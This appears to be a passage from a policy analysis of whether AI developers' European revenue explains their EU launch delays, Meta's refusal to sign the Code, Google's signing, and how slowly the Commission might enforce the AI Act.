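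The formula implies that leaving the EU altogether is rarely profitable, and no developer has left. This is weak support for the formula, because almost any theory of business would predict the same. Anthropic earned so little in Europe in 2023 and 2024 that it would have lost hardly any money by staying away, yet it spent money to enter. It must have been considering future sales, which the formula leaves out because it covers only one year.

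Developers have delayed EU launches more often than they have left the market, but they still launched about nine in ten models there on time. Delays became less common as European revenue rose. Privacy rules also became clearer and compliance teams grew during the same years, so the record can't show how much each change contributed to the decline.

Meta's conduct best fits the idea that developers with less AI revenue are less willing to comply. It had the least AI revenue and the highest rate of delayed and withheld releases, and it was the only company to refuse to sign the Code. But even if revenue had nothing to do with signing, there would be a one-in-four chance that the only company to refuse was the one with the least AI revenue. Meta's higher rate of delays adds little evidence, because the delays and the refusal may have the same cause. Meta relies more than the other developers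 on personal data from its social networks, which exposes it to privacy law, and its managers have openly opposed EU regulation.

Google is a partial counterexample. It also earns only a small part of its revenue from selling AI directly, but it signed the Code, possibly because its business cloud customers want a supplier that can show it complies with the law. Muse Spark's release in Europe shows that low revenue alone does not lead a company to withhold a model.

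The record contains the least evidence about deliberate rule-breaking. The formula implies that OpenAI and Anthropic could profit from breaking a rule that is expensive to follow if they expected only a fine, but the Commission has not shown that either has broken one. No one knows how quickly it would act if they did.

The Commission's record under other laws suggests that it could be slow. In January 2026 it opened an investigation of the social network X under the Digital Services Act, after users made the chatbot Grok produce sexualised images of real people, including children. The case was still open on 3 December, when *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) described it as one in which there is least doubt that the content is illegal. The day before, the Commission had sent Google, Apple and Meta new requests under the same law about apps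 that make fake nude images, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

If an AI Act investigation began in January 2027 and also took at least ten months, it would last until November or later. During that time, a developer could keep selling in Europe without paying to comply, unless the Commission used its power to restrict the model first.
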